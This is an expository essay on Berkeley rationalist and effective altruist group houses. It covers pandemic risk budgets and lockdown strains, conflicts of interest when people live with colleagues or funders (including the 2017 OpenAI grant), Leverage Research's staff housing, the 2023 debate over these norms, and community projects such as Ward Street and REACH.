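A risk budget gives every resident the same allowance, whatever they earn. A commenter objected that charging for risk would let richer residents take more of it than poorer ones, which clashes with the equality most group houses assume. In the 15-person house, which also charged for risk, one of the richer residents took more risk than others. The resident who described the system reported no conflict over this, and thought poorer housemates got a good deal because the payments were worth more to them than the added risk. That depends on the price being high enough. The house did not charge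 for essential trips, such as collecting a prescription.

A weekly risk budget can produce odd decisions. *Mildly against COVID risk budgets* argues that a risk someone has already taken shouldn't affect later decisions. If coffee with a friend is worth 60 microCOVIDs on Monday, it is normally worth 60 on Friday too, even if a trip to the dentist has used up the week's allowance. If the house charges for risk instead, the resident pays $60 on either day and decides whether seeing the friend is worth it. *Risk Budgets vs. Basic Decision Theory* partly defends budgets. They can come close to the best policy if, among other things, the benefit of extra outings is roughly proportional to their risk and the limit is about right. Trading unused allowances would have removed much of the difference between a budget and a charge. One house of about seven people allowed this, but hardly anyone except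 couples traded.

Neither system showed how risky a particular friend was. Residents of the seven-person trading house spent most of their effort on what one of them called "giant disagreements" about how dangerous different activities were. First dates were especially difficult at Ibasho. According to passages from Gregory Barber's Wired report that Longreads reprinted, the housemates wanted to know how often a new person shopped for groceries, whom they lived with and whether they went to a gym. Stephanie Bachar, a resident, found asking these questions uncomfortable, as though she were accusing her friends of behaving badly. Sarah Dobro, the doctor, was used to such talks because she was polyamorous.

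Explicit numbers made it possible to notice mistakes. The 15-person house later calculated that its estimated exposure had totaled about 0.3% over roughly a year. The resident who checked suspected that the house had overestimated the danger at the start and never revisited the figure. The resident of the trading house guessed that its cap of about 1% a year had also been too strict. Both houses had the numbers they needed to relax earlier, but somebody had to reopen the discussion, and by then most people dreaded doing so.

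### Lockdown and the break-ups

mingyuan's *takeaways from one year of lockdown* (2021) and the discussion under it describe how that dread built up. Many people had expected a month or two of precautions, and a month of severe rules seemed sensible while nobody knew how deadly the virus was. One resident's house planned to shut itself in for a month and then think again. When the month ended, everyone was too tired of negotiating to start over. mingyuan kept asking whether one or two more months would be bearable, and never whether a whole year was worth it.

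The calculator came out in August 2020, after many houses had been through months of this. One participant said that by then, following its recommendations was easier than inventing something better. It helped in houses where people could still agree to use it. A LessWrong reviewer who had found it useful for "group house harmony" said housemates could agree on a risk budget and trust one another to do the calculations.

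That trust was missing in mingyuan's house. The house began the year with about ten people, including couples, best friends, and a squatter the others worked hard to remove. If a resident wanted to hug a friend from another bubble of ten, the decision affected 20 people. The friend might send a spreadsheet of microCOVIDs but admit to not having filled it in reliably, and mingyuan's own housemates hadn't kept theirs up either. Without records that people believed, a budget couldn't replace a house meeting, and mingyuan gave up.

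People also took precautions to stay acceptable to others. One commenter avoided friends who took risks, mainly because fewer people in the community would then be willing to meet the commenter, and realised that this put the same pressure on everyone else. Shaya said a person's riskiness had become "almost a currency" in his circle. No single house could remove this pressure by choosing a better price for risk. An Event Horizon resident could pay $60 for coffee and still be unwelcome at a house that allowed 4 microCOVIDs a week.

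Residents disagreed about whether the rules or the confinement did more harm. A married commenter blamed the rules, explaining that agreeing to go on bike rides had taken one conversation with a spouse but would have taken eight in a large house, where it was easiest for nobody to do anything. Another person lost a couple of months of intellectual work to the stress of negotiating precautions, then felt much better after renting a place alone, even though the pandemic was still going on.

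Others thought much of the trouble came from being shut in with so many people. One participant, who had compared experiences with more than 50 people, said that those living with one other person had a far better time than those in group houses, with perhaps one exception. This was partly because they had less to negotiate, but they also found it easier to avoid the other person when necessary, build a routine, and notice loneliness and do something about it. People in full houses could be tired of company and still miss their friends.

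It's impossible to separate the two causes in these stories, because moving out ended both the meetings and the crowding. The seven-person house is a better test, since the same people stayed and changed only their rules. Its improvement suggests the constant need for permission caused much of the harm, but the new rules also let residents go out more often, which relieved some of the confinement. Living in a larger house made both problems worse. Someone who spent the pandemic in a house of about five, with people they had known for years, found the negotiations annoying but manageable and was glad of the company.

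One commenter argued that people who couldn't cope with a day of hard negotiation should let others decide, since a year of strict lockdown was a much heavier burden to place on housemates. Another replied that the exhausted people still had to live there, and that it was better to split into smaller houses early. The second view is more persuasive for a home, though splitting up meant somebody had to move out at a very bad time.

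In *reflections on lockdown, two years out* (2023), mingyuan, a resident, estimated that three quarters of Berkeley's pre-pandemic group houses closed in 2020 and never reopened, and that probably less than a quarter of the city's hundreds of rationalists stayed through lockdown. MIRI's staff had left Berkeley and CFAR had almost ceased to exist, so many people had lost their main reason to pay Berkeley rents, and quarrels can't explain all the departures. Some people went back to their families or moved to the countryside.

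mingyuan's own house had eight rooms and at one point only three residents. If the rooms had cost $1,100 each, like those near Ward Street in 2017, the three would have had to find more than $2,900 a month apiece unless someone else helped. They considered giving up more than once. They stayed, mostly at the urging of the LessWrong team, because they hoped to rebuild the community, though they had no assurance that anyone would come back. Asked later whether it had been worth it, mingyuan said that staying in Berkeley probably had been, and that the lockdown had not.

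## Living with colleagues, employers and funders

Rockwell's *An Incomplete List of Things I Think EAs Probably Shouldn't Do*, a post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists living with coworkers first. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, replied in 2023 that his team had built the LessWrong site in the living room of Event Horizon, a Berkeley group house. He thought this had hurt nobody and had helped the organisation survive the pandemic.

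### Who lived with whom

Event Horizon is the clearest Berkeley example of a home that doubled as an office. Rockwell had objected most strongly to people living with someone they manage. Habryka didn't say which of his colleagues lived in the house or who reported to whom, so his example supports working from a shared living room more than it supports that arrangement.

Staff of AI companies also lived with people from safety groups. For example, the Berkeley house advertised in 2023 had residents from OpenAI and the university safety centre CHAI. A CHAI researcher there could learn from housemates how people at a leading company saw the field. But the advertisement did not give job titles. If the OpenAI residents also worked on safety, the household was less mixed than their employers suggest.

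The best account of managers living with their staff comes from Michelle Hutchinson, who over about ten years has lived with close collaborators, people who in effect managed her, and people she managed. She doesn't say where, but at least some of these homes were probably in England. According to the Martin Skadal podcast's *Michelle Hutchinson*, she took a doctorate at Oxford while handling the operational side of setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. Her experience therefore can't be counted as evidence about Berkeley houses in particular, though the problems she describes would arise anywhere.

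Karen Hao makes a much broader claim in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived, partied and dated only with one another. She gives no figures. The known households show that some people's lives did overlap this much, but not how common it was.

### The San Francisco house and the OpenAI grant

The most consequential household on record included a grantmaker and two employees of an organisation he helped to fund. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. The page explaining the grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017) ends with a disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, lived "in the same house as Holden".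 This was Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, who had questioned the Singularity Institute's staff for GiveWell six years earlier. He was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The disclosure doesn't give the house's location. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin reported in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that Karnofsky and both Amodeis lived in a group house in San Francisco, across the bay from the Berkeley and Oakland scene, in 2016. It was probably the same house the following March, although the article doesn't mention Christiano. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, also report that Karnofsky and Dario Amodei had been roommates, and that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei lived with Dario while they were engaged.

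Amodei and Christiano worked for the grant's recipient and advised its funder. Open Philanthropy wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best fit for its criteria, and that this judgement rested largely on its technical advisers' views. It didn't say which advisers, so it is unclear whether Amodei and Christiano helped to recommend their own employer.

The grant also put Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. He would be supervising an organisation that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from the research it would fund, and it thought the informal ties between the two staffs would help them communicate. That is plausible, since people speak more frankly to someone they trust.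 But a director may also find it harder to challenge researchers he lives with. The disclosure mentions no safeguard, such as Karnofsky withdrawing from particular decisions.

It's hard to say how much the shared house added to Karnofsky's conflict of interest, which his engagement would have made serious even if he had lived alone. The house extended the conflict to Christiano, who had no family tie to him. The family connection also outlasted the shared house. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, the AI company that the Amodeis founded with others after leaving OpenAI, and began working on its rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

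Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that the organisation has generally kept disclosures like the one from 2017 internal since August of that year, five months after the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy removed most of the old ones from its website because some seemed to intrude on the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand a grant. The policy also defends funding people whom staff know personally, on the grounds that refusing to do so would rule out some of the best opportunities.

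Open Philanthropy staff who investigate grants must tell the people who approve the grants about any relevant relationship. They are asked to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anything else that might create a conflict, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then identifies which conflicts require action. The list doesn't specifically mention housemates, but a housemate who is a grantee would presumably count under "any other interests".

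This system may protect grant decisions well enough, but outsiders can no longer check whether it does. A commenter on the EA Forum pointed out that if a situation like the one in 2017 happened again, the public might never hear of it. The lack of later disclosures is therefore not evidence that grantmakers stopped living with grantees.

### What living together changes at work

Ideas spread faster in a shared house because nobody has to arrange a meeting. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, knew Daniela Amodei from the payments company Stripe and began spending time at the San Francisco house. One day in early 2016, he, Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who was then at Google, debated how to build AI. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. The other two doubted that it was wise to share the most dramatic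 expectations with the public. Dario Amodei wanted to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was advancing.

A founder, a company researcher and a funder talked that afternoon, but nobody took minutes. According to To Vima, Brockman came away believing that the other two didn't want the public to know what was happening at the frontier of AI. The position the article attributes to them is weaker than that. Years later he saw the exchange as an example of a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. The journalists spoke to people close to both companies after a bitter split, so the conversation may have come to seem more important in retrospect.

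Residents can also help housemates find work. A resident who knows whether a housemate keeps promises can recommend that person to an employer who trusts the resident's judgement. Jeff Kaufman, an effective altruist who owned a shared house in Boston with his wife, described being recruited through housemates. Around 2016 one of them recruited another to a company with effective altruist aims, and the following year the two recruited Kaufman. Three of the company's roughly five Boston employees then lived in the house. None of them reported to another, and Kaufman thought the risk of living with colleagues was too small to justify turning down the job.

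Recruiting from a group house in San Francisco went more slowly. Brockman tried to recruit Dario Amodei and another resident for OpenAI's founding team in 2015, but both declined. Amodei joined in mid-2016, impressed by the people OpenAI had hired, and Brockman later recruited Daniela as well. He had met her at Stripe rather than through the house, so he might have hired her anyway.

A housemate's recommendation is better evidence of character than of skill. Someone who pays the rent on time and keeps their temper may still be a poor programmer. Employers who rely on such recommendations will also overlook good applicants who live elsewhere. Elizabeth, a participant in the 2023 discussion, defended trial periods of work partly because she expected that without them, employers would fall back on references from people they knew, making effective altruist jobs even more of a club.

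Residents can also hear news before the rest of their team. Suppose a manager mentions over dinner on Sunday that a new project will start in the autumn. Her housemate offers to run it, and she agrees. When she announces the project on Monday, the most interesting job is already taken, though she never meant to exclude anyone. Hutchinson advised people to watch for this, and to check whether they were discussing projects with housemates, or giving them responsibilities, for no work-related reason. She was most concerned about new recruits, who already have to join a group of people who know and trust one another.

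Colleagues outside the house may notice the closeness even when it does no harm. Amodei's circle at OpenAI became known as "the pandas", apparently because he wore a panda outfit to his sister's costume-themed wedding to Karnofsky. People who get the joke because they were there have an advantage that a new employee can't gain by working hard.

Work disputes then carry over into the house. Rockwell worried that an argument about campaign strategy could turn into one about whose turn it was to wash the dishes. Another participant asked what would happen if a housemate had to be fired. The manager would know before the housemate did, and might have to share a kitchen with them for several evenings without mentioning it. A manager who was also the master tenant would still have to collect rent from the housemate after ending their salary.

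The later quarrels at OpenAI are weak evidence for this danger. In 2020 its leaders wrote hostile reviews of one another, and the Amodeis shouted at the chief executive, Sam Altman, in a conference room. But Altman and Brockman had not been the Amodeis' housemates, and the causes Hagey and Jin describe were mostly power, credit and broken promises.

### Hutchinson's and Wise's advice

Hutchinson was glad to have lived with colleagues, but she didn't think everyone should try it. Colleagues who live together find it hard to get a break from one another, and they end up hearing about family troubles and seeing one another cry. She noted that ordinary business advice is against living with colleagues, especially for managers and the people they manage. A manager may favour a housemate over other staff, or appear to. She suggested that people unsure they could handle this might do better not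 to live with their manager or staff.

She recommended that colleagues discuss their living habits before moving in together, because people can work together for years without learning them. Her list covered tidiness, noise, visitors, working hours and whether they preferred to settle disagreements through a long talk or a short text message. Effective altruists may also need to discuss their morals. One person may be upset by watching others eat meat, while another may refuse to recycle because the time could go into work. A colleague's partner who is also moving in should have a say.

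Hutchinson had tried three rules about work:

- Nobody discusses work at home. She used this rule with a colleague with whom she had an uneasy working relationship, and they even avoided asking "how was your day?" They became lifelong friends.
- People discuss work in one room only. Anyone who wanted to raise it had to ask the other person to move, which made them consider whether it could wait.
- People discuss work whenever they like. She had lived under this rule most often, but she tried to offer the others first and check that everyone was really happy with it.

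Hutchinson preferred to begin with a strict rule and relax it later, since it is awkward to tell a housemate they have been talking about work too much. This is harder for someone who lives with their manager, because a junior employee may claim not to mind work talk to avoid seeming uncommitted. She therefore put the responsibility on managers to make sure the people they managed were comfortable.

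Managers also had to be careful about remarks and habits that would be harmless between other housemates. A question about someone's day can sound like a request for a progress report. If a manager worries aloud about a late project, the person responsible for it may take this as a complaint. Hutchinson suggested that managers avoid working too much in the living room late at night or at weekends. An employee may already know that the manager works on Saturdays, but it is much harder to relax when the manager is working beside them.

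Some of her precautions depend on the employer. She recommended that the junior person have a mentor at about the manager's level but on another team, who could notice trouble early. Colleagues could also agree in advance that someone else would take over as manager if the household ran into difficulty. An organisation of fifty people could easily arrange this, but one of four may have nobody else to take over.

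It is also reasonable to stop living with colleagues. Hutchinson and one colleague stopped living together after a few months, partly because they had different standards of tidiness and wanted more distance from work. They were sad about it, but it didn't harm their relationship in the long run. She acknowledged that moving out can be hard to afford. In a rent-controlled Berkeley home, the remaining housemates may also lose their low rent when someone leaves.

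Hutchinson also saw benefits that she could hardly have got from an office. When she was bereaved, a colleague she lived with made sure everyone at work knew, so she didn't have to work out whom to tell. People who shared her home for a summer while collaborating on a short project also became easier to work with on later ones.

Julia Wise, whose work at the Centre for Effective Altruism includes helping people with problems in the community, advised a friend who was starting a job at an organisation concerned with existential risk (*Advice to a new EA org employee*, 2022). She warned that an ambitious employer whose staff expected powerful AI soon would not protect its employees from burnout, so they would have to protect themselves. She said that work, housing, dating and friendship were closely entwined for many people there, and suggested that her friend decide how far to join in by looking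 at their own past. Someone who had been through bitter break-ups, or had clashed with housemates or colleagues, should probably keep these parts of life more separate, she wrote.

Wise also pointed out that a friend from another team might be in the newcomer's management chain within six months or a year. If two people sign a twelve-month lease as equals, one may be managing the other before it ends. This weakens the common reply that it's fine for people of similar rank to live together. Housemates in this position would do well to agree at the start what to do if one of them is promoted.

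### Homes run by an employer

When an employer provides housing, an employee who quits has to find a new job and a new home at the same time. The Singularity Institute provided housing at Benton House in Santa Clara, but most fellows came for a short stay and expected to leave.

Metz reports that Leverage Research, which studied psychology among other things, had its live-in headquarters in an Oakland group house, and that the first international effective altruism summit took place there in 2013.

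People Brennan interviewed said that Leverage's researchers all lived together, which had seemed a reasonable way to save money. Leverage also handled their meals, transport and post. They mostly made friends and dated within the group. Much of the work involved long sessions examining their own minds and past traumas, and Leverage made sure that anyone who had a breakdown as a result was looked after.

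Each of these services can help someone who has just moved to an expensive city and may be grateful for a room, a cooked dinner and colleagues who care how they are, but together they can isolate people. A researcher who eats at work has one less reason to meet a friend in town, and one who dates a colleague has fewer evenings with people outside the organisation. After a year or two, anyone with doubts about the job might have only other employees to discuss them with. To leave, they would have to replace a salary, a home and most of their friends within a few weeks. Many lost touch with people outside, and some who left found they couldn't manage ordinary life alone.

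The wider community unintentionally made Leverage's researchers more isolated. Leverage had a poor reputation among rationalists, so its researchers often had to defend or apologise for their employer at parties. As a result, they went to fewer parties and saw even less of people who might have helped them leave.

Shared housing can't explain everything that went wrong. Brennan found that some of Leverage's research groups stayed fairly normal to the end while others became abusive, even though all the researchers lived together. The 2013 summit also shows that an organisation whose headquarters is also a home can still fill it with outsiders. Housing probably did more to keep people in a bad group than to make the group bad. Leverage disliked firing people and moved those who didn't fit in one team to another, so they usually stayed in the organisation that housed them.

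Brennan advised keeping work, housing and therapy separate. One interviewee suggested that people worried about their own project ask themselves whether they regularly leave the house and, if there is an office, whether they regularly leave both.

In 2023 Lightcone had a more limited arrangement, offering one employee free housing at its event venue in return for being on call at night. Habryka found employer housing in general "kind of dicey" but thought this was a fair trade, and noted that the city had zoned part of the building for a caretaker. The case for the arrangement is good, since somebody has to be there at night and it covers only one person. Rockwell, who had worked in a field where staff often lived on site, replied that living on site was sometimes great and sometimes horrible. Rockwell said people hesitated to quit because they would lose their homes, and had little privacy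 or sense of control over their lives.

### The 2023 dispute over norms

Rockwell published the list on 8 September 2023, ten months after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which led effective altruists to argue about which of their habits were unsafe. In it, Rockwell advised people not to live with coworkers, particularly those they managed, or with their funders or grantees, particularly where nobody was handling the conflict of interest. Rockwell also advised employers not to house staff except for a very short period fixed in advance, and thought that calling private homes "EA" group houses had large drawbacks that few people had discussed.

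The post was less strict than its title. Rockwell asked people either to avoid these arrangements or to assess the risks seriously and keep reassessing them. Habryka objected that readers would remember the "probably shouldn't" and that a guide to when each arrangement was appropriate would be more useful. Much of the debate that followed was about a ban, though Rockwell hadn't proposed one and nobody had the power to enforce one.

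A participant called chinscratch made the main argument against a ban on effective altruists living together. Under a ban, chinscratch argued, they would pay "many thousands of dollars extra" each month for homes and offices, money that could otherwise go to charity. They would also be lonelier and waste time commuting. chinscratch suspected that the movement was turning into a cautious bureaucracy that adds a rule after every visible scandal and never notices the harm its rules do.

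titotal, another participant, replied that this applied only to places with extremely high rents and housing shortages, such as the Bay Area. titotal lived in a city that people considered expensive, shared a house with people who weren't coworkers, and cycled to work. A ban on living with coworkers would have made no difference. titotal also suggested that organisations with no strong reason to be in the Bay Area consider cheaper cities, where employees could afford their own homes. Somebody else answered that people went to San Francisco and London for the jobs, research and power, as well as for friends.

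titotal may have conceded too much. At 2025 rents, a Berkeley resident who moves from a typical three-bedroom house to a one-bedroom flat pays $915 more a month, so ten people would pay $9,150 more between them. But a rule against living with coworkers would not force anyone to live alone. A resident who replaced a coworker with a friend from another organisation would pay the same rent as before, even in Berkeley. The extra cost would come mainly from finding that friend. If a room in the $5,500 Ward Street house stood empty for two more months during the search, the other four residents would lose $2,200, or $550 each, and they would lose it only once.

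The argument about rent is stronger against a rule that stops effective altruists from living with one another at all, which seems to be the rule chinscratch had in mind. Another participant, Pablo, made the strongest version of the argument, which is that such a rule would hurt effective altruists by making any shared home harder to find, even if they were no better than anyone else as housemates. Using a group house as an office also saves money. The LessWrong team would have had to pay for another workspace without Event Horizon's living room.

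Yonatan Cale didn't think the cost should decide the matter. He treated an employee's ability to quit and still have somewhere to stay as a basic protection that nobody should trade away for money, even money that would save lives. He compared the trade to stealing in order to buy bed nets against malaria. chinscratch replied that people all over the world would risk homelessness if they quit their jobs, but agreed that employees needed to be able to challenge their bosses, and suggested cheaper ways to protect them:

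- Employees rent directly from a landlord, so that nobody they work with controls their home.
- An employer that provides free housing promises in advance that anyone who quits or gets fired can stay for, say, three months.
- The movement pays for a hardship fund or severance payments large enough that nobody is afraid to resign.
- People choose housemates from outside the movement when they have no other reason to prefer one.

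Cale mostly agreed, and these measures address his main concern. A three-month guarantee would have helped a Leverage researcher who had nowhere to go, though it wouldn't have replaced lost friends. It does little for someone like titotal, who described living with a boss in a house that was also the office as "my own personal hell" and would refuse such a job at once. An organisation that houses staff this way saves on rent, but some people it might have wanted to hire will never apply.

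Kaufman had seen nearly everything on the list turn out well in Boston. Rockwell answered that most of these arrangements would be fine or tolerable nine times out of ten, but so harmful the tenth time that they might not be worth the risk. Kaufman was also unusually well placed because he is married to Wise, who deals with such problems professionally.

In 2025 another reader objected that Rockwell had undervalued the nine good cases. The reader thought the benefit of a good arrangement was closer to 100 or even 1,000 points than to 10, against a loss of 1,000 when things went wrong. The numbers were only illustrative, but at Rockwell's odds, ten households would together lose 910 points if each good one were worth 10, lose 100 if each were worth 100, and gain 8,000 if each were worth 1,000. The total is positive only if the benefit of each good household is more than a ninth of the harm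 done by the bad one.

Nobody knows the real values, and the total doesn't show who bears the loss. If a manager and an employee live together and fall out, the employee is more likely than the manager to lose a job or home. One participant noticed that Kaufman's examples mostly involved people with little power over each other, and thought the risk might grow exponentially with the difference in power. That difference seems a better basis for a rule than living together. Such a rule would not affect the two-company house in Berkeley, but it would discourage a director from sharing a flat with a new assistant.

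One participant, Linch, argued that the duty to follow rules about funders lay mainly with grantmakers, because they have promised their employer and its donors to judge fairly and grantees have not. Rockwell agreed. Linch also thought the rule covered too many different situations. Investigating a grant to one's only flatmate without telling anyone was plainly wrong, but donating to a housemate's charity as a birthday present was usually fine if the donor was honest with themselves about why. In cases between these, a well-run foundation could have a grantmaker withdraw from a decision involving someone close to them.

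Another participant doubted that withdrawal was always enough, because the remaining grantmakers may all be close friends of the one who steps aside and still favor that person's housemate. Withdrawal might also have been inadequate for the OpenAI grant. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, so if he had withdrawn, the decision might have fallen to people who worked for him.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules can harm grantees too. A friend of Elizabeth's did hundreds of hours of unpaid work for effective altruist causes while weaker projects in the same field received grants. She wasn't assertive enough to push for payment, and her partner worked for a major grantmaker. In Berkeley, where funders, researchers and job applicants may all know one another, a newcomer could likewise lose a chance of funding if the only room available is in a house with a grantmaker.

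## From private houses to neighbourhoods and public venues

Newcomers who found a room elsewhere avoided such conflicts, but they could easily miss the dinners and parties at group houses, which were mostly by invitation. Sarah Spikes had lived in rationalist and similar houses in Berkeley since 2015 and had helped to find and fund them. She volunteered for a welcoming committee and became the contact for newcomers who wrote through a community website. When they asked how to get involved, she had to tell them that most of the interesting conversations happened at private events, and that she couldn't really invite them to other people's. She offered to meet them first so that she could vouch for them, but they rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again.

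Some hosts were wary of strangers because they couldn't tell whether they would be good company. A public place where people could meet first would help with that. But Spikes, commenting under the name stardust, wrote that many people in the community didn't want to meet anyone new because they already had as many friends as they could keep up with. A public place wouldn't give them more time for new friends. *the sf bay area* quotes someone's summary of a solstice celebration. According to the summary, the theme turned out to be that people kept arriving on a promise of community and finding a few well-connected people whose time everyone wanted.

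### Ward Street

Neighbours can meet without an invitation, which is one attraction of putting several houses on the same street. Ward Street in Berkeley already had four rationalist houses in 2017, when Katja Grace and Scott Alexander announced that they had first claim to four more, which had 19 or 20 bedrooms in total and were all owned by one landlord. Grace hoped that neighbours would eventually share services too, with one person mowing everybody's lawn and one excellent washing machine replacing five bad ones.

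The tenants didn't control the houses, however. When a tenant moves out, the landlord will probably choose someone from outside the community, and a street seldom has several houses free at once. *I Want To Live In A Baugruppe* raised both problems that year, but several commenters were more hopeful and said that landlords often like to rent to friends of good tenants. One commenter's landlord let friends apply before advertising and charged them less than the market rent. Rationalists had also taken over a four-unit building called Godric's Hollow one flat at a time, though a commenter noted that this would be hard to arrange on purpose, because the landlord there was a fan of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction.

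Having one landlord, whom the group had found fairly reasonable, made it easier to expand on Ward Street. But that landlord could also have broken up half of the eight-house cluster by selling or raising rents.

Little evidence survives of what happened next. An undated announcement quoted on the wiki page described Ward Street as quickly becoming the centre of the Berkeley scene, and advertised a three-bedroom house there whose residents were leaving. An editor left the note "Ward Street stuff" in the page's section on how the Bay Area became a hub, but nobody seems to have expanded it. There also seems to be no record of whether the group filled the four extra houses. If it did, and the street's houses survived the pandemic in 2020 at the rate mingyuan estimated for Berkeley as a whole, about two of the eight would have remained.

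Ward Street was probably no longer the centre by the mid-2020s. *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay Area June 2025* (Philippon, Czynski and Screwtape, 2024) listed dinners, meetups, a choir, housing boards and offices, but nothing on Ward Street. Some rationalists may well still live there, since the index was meant for visitors and didn't list private homes.

### The baugruppe and families in group houses

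In the 2017 proposal, a baugruppe is a building of private homes whose residents share some space and know one another well. The writer lived with a spouse in a four-bedroom house and liked having housemates and guests, but giving three children their own rooms would leave no space for either. Housemates could also help parents by watching a baby during a meal or a trip to the bathroom, which is too small a favour to ask of a friend who lives ten minutes' drive away.

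The writer thought there was enough demand for two buildings of ten to twenty adults, one in the East Bay and one in the South Bay. Homes would be close enough together for older children to share a flat with their friends while their parents supervised from next door. Residents could share cars, as people at Benton House had. The writer saw Benton House as rough proof that 20 rationalists could live together, but wanted the new buildings to have fewer bunk beds.

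More than 50 people replied that they were interested. Many lived in Canada, Australia or Europe, or said they would join only if the building was somewhere other than the Bay Area. One liked the idea but didn't know many rationalists in person and would have felt odd moving in with them straight away. A commenter who had read a guide to founding communities warned that most supporters might change their minds when they had to put down a lot of money.

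The money would have been hard to raise even from committed people. One participant, after very little research, found hotels and blocks of flats for sale at about $150,000 a unit. Another suggested that three settled people or couples could take on an eight-unit building. At that price, each would be responsible for $400,000, and together they would need tenants for the other five homes. A commenter who had once tried to start a cohousing community described problems with spreading the cost more widely. Few banks outside New York City will lend to residents buying shares in a cooperative, and if residents buy their flats individually instead, the group can't control who buys them later. In some communities, investors had bought flats and let them to anyone while they waited for the neighbours' efforts to raise the value.

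The same commenter believed that fair housing law would stop the group from insisting on rationalist buyers. Another participant replied that the federal law protects particular groups, and that non-rationalists don't seem to be one of them. Neither was giving a lawyer's opinion, and someone suggested paying for one. Members of a single household generally have more freedom to choose whom they live with, so group houses avoided a question that people buying a building of separate flats together would have had to settle.

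Another long argument was about child abuse. One commenter warned that a shared building would give more adults access to each child, and that nobody can tell in a few hours whether a stranger is safe. Others disputed the statistics and argued that isolated children are in more danger than children with several trusted adults nearby. A participant suggested always having at least two adults watch the children, to reduce the risk while keeping most of the benefit of shared childcare.

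Supporters started an online group to plan a Bay Area baugruppe, but there is no sign that it ever acquired a building. One parent in the discussion had considered cohousing but settled for something simpler. The parent and their husband bought a six-bedroom house, lived in two of the bedrooms and rented out the others. Their housemates would not have bought shares, because they didn't know how long they would stay.

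Other families brought up children in ordinary group houses. Later in 2017, a LessWrong commenter knew of three in the Bay Area, Nexus, Asgard and Onward, where children lived and housemates were expected to help with childcare. The commenter was about to move to Onward and expected to work part-time, with a husband working full-time, without paying for day care. The comment was written before the move, so it doesn't show how much the housemates actually helped. Another family was setting up a homeschooling centre in Berkeley and thought it could charge half the price of day care or a private school. Someone objected that if capable parents had to build their own school, the Bay Area must be a terrible place to raise children. That seems too strong, but it does suggest that these families had few affordable alternatives.

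Parents who lived apart from their friends could lose touch with them. One said that people without children stop inviting a couple after about a dozen refusals, even though the couple still likes to be asked. This parent could see friends at half past five or at nine, but not at eight, when the children were going to bed. A housemate can wait an hour, but friends who live elsewhere have to plan around bedtime or come to the parents' home, and many give up.

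### REACH

Spikes's first idea for a public meeting place was to buy a disused church. In February 2018 she started a weekly effective altruism meetup in CFAR's office, where guests had to get past a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked lift. Then the ground floor of Event Horizon became available. It had been an office for CFAR and MIRI, then a café where rationalists met, and most recently four hastily built bedrooms. Spikes paid the $4,500 rent for March herself and spent about $1,000 more on snacks, supplies and other needs. She called it the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. At that rent, the bedrooms could have housed four people for $1,125 each, close to the price of a room on Ward Street.

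The Centre for Effective Altruism, where Spikes had worked until February, refused her a grant. It said that her group had no track record and that she hadn't defined success clearly enough. BERI, another funder, also refused, at least partly because REACH didn't yet have charitable status. Spikes paid April's rent herself and began asking for monthly donations online. Alexander and others publicised the appeal, and supporters pledged $2,500 a month in just over two weeks. Together with one-off gifts and payments from overnight guests, this barely covered the rent.

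The place held three to six events in a typical week. Effective altruism meetups drew between 10 and 25 people, and game days drew closer to 40. At least 100 came to a LessWrong relaunch party, which spread upstairs into Event Horizon. The two guest rooms were occupied about 25% of the time in March, 60% in April and 75% to 80% in May. They helped visitors who didn't yet have a friend in Berkeley to ask for a couch. Spikes recommended them for stays of a few days to a few weeks while people looked for something longer.

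In June the landlord raised the rent to $6,000 and asked Spikes to decide by 1 July whether to sign a year's lease. *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH* (Wild, Alexanian and Arnold, 2018) asked supporters to pledge another $2,260 a month or donate about $27,000 within two days. It also explained that moving REACH into an ordinary house would require a city permit, which would take five to eight months at best. Cheaper commercial premises usually required a lease of three to five years, too long for a project that might not last. Pledges passed $5,000 a month before the deadline, and Spikes signed a lease until 31 August 2019.

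The finances remained tight. According to the *Berkeley REACH Supporters Update* (2018), written that September, pledges had fallen to $4,478 a month and guests were paying about $1,500, which together came to just short of the $6,000 rent. REACH had savings from one-off gifts and expected a grant for a part-time manager, but Spikes had taken a 20-hour-a-week job elsewhere to support herself.

Visitors signed in 909 times between 26 April and 30 August, about 50 times a week. At the higher rent, each recorded visit cost about $27. Spikes guessed that at most 80% of visitors signed in, which would lower the cost per visit to $22 or less. There were about 300 different visitors, so $20 a month from each would have covered the rent.

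A critic who had visited from abroad asked why a community of hundreds had trouble supporting the centre if it really wanted one. The critic suspected that only a minority cared about it, and saw no reason for grantmakers to make up the difference. The worry is reasonable, but donations understate what such a place is worth. It most helps people who haven't arrived yet, or who have just arrived and are looking for work. Established members with good salaries can afford to donate, but they need the centre less because they already have living rooms to meet in.

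The critic also proposed cheaper substitutes, such as using CFAR's office for meetings and paying group houses to take in visitors. Arnold replied that even small inconveniences stop people from holding events. Someone would have to be at CFAR's door all day, which would cost about $40,000 a year, and CFAR sometimes needed the rooms itself. That cost is well below REACH's yearly rent of $72,000, so his argument depends on how much people valued being able to drop in. He was more persuasive about the houses. Residents were often happy to host public events, but found it stressful when, as sometimes happened, they wanted their home to themselves after promising it to somebody.

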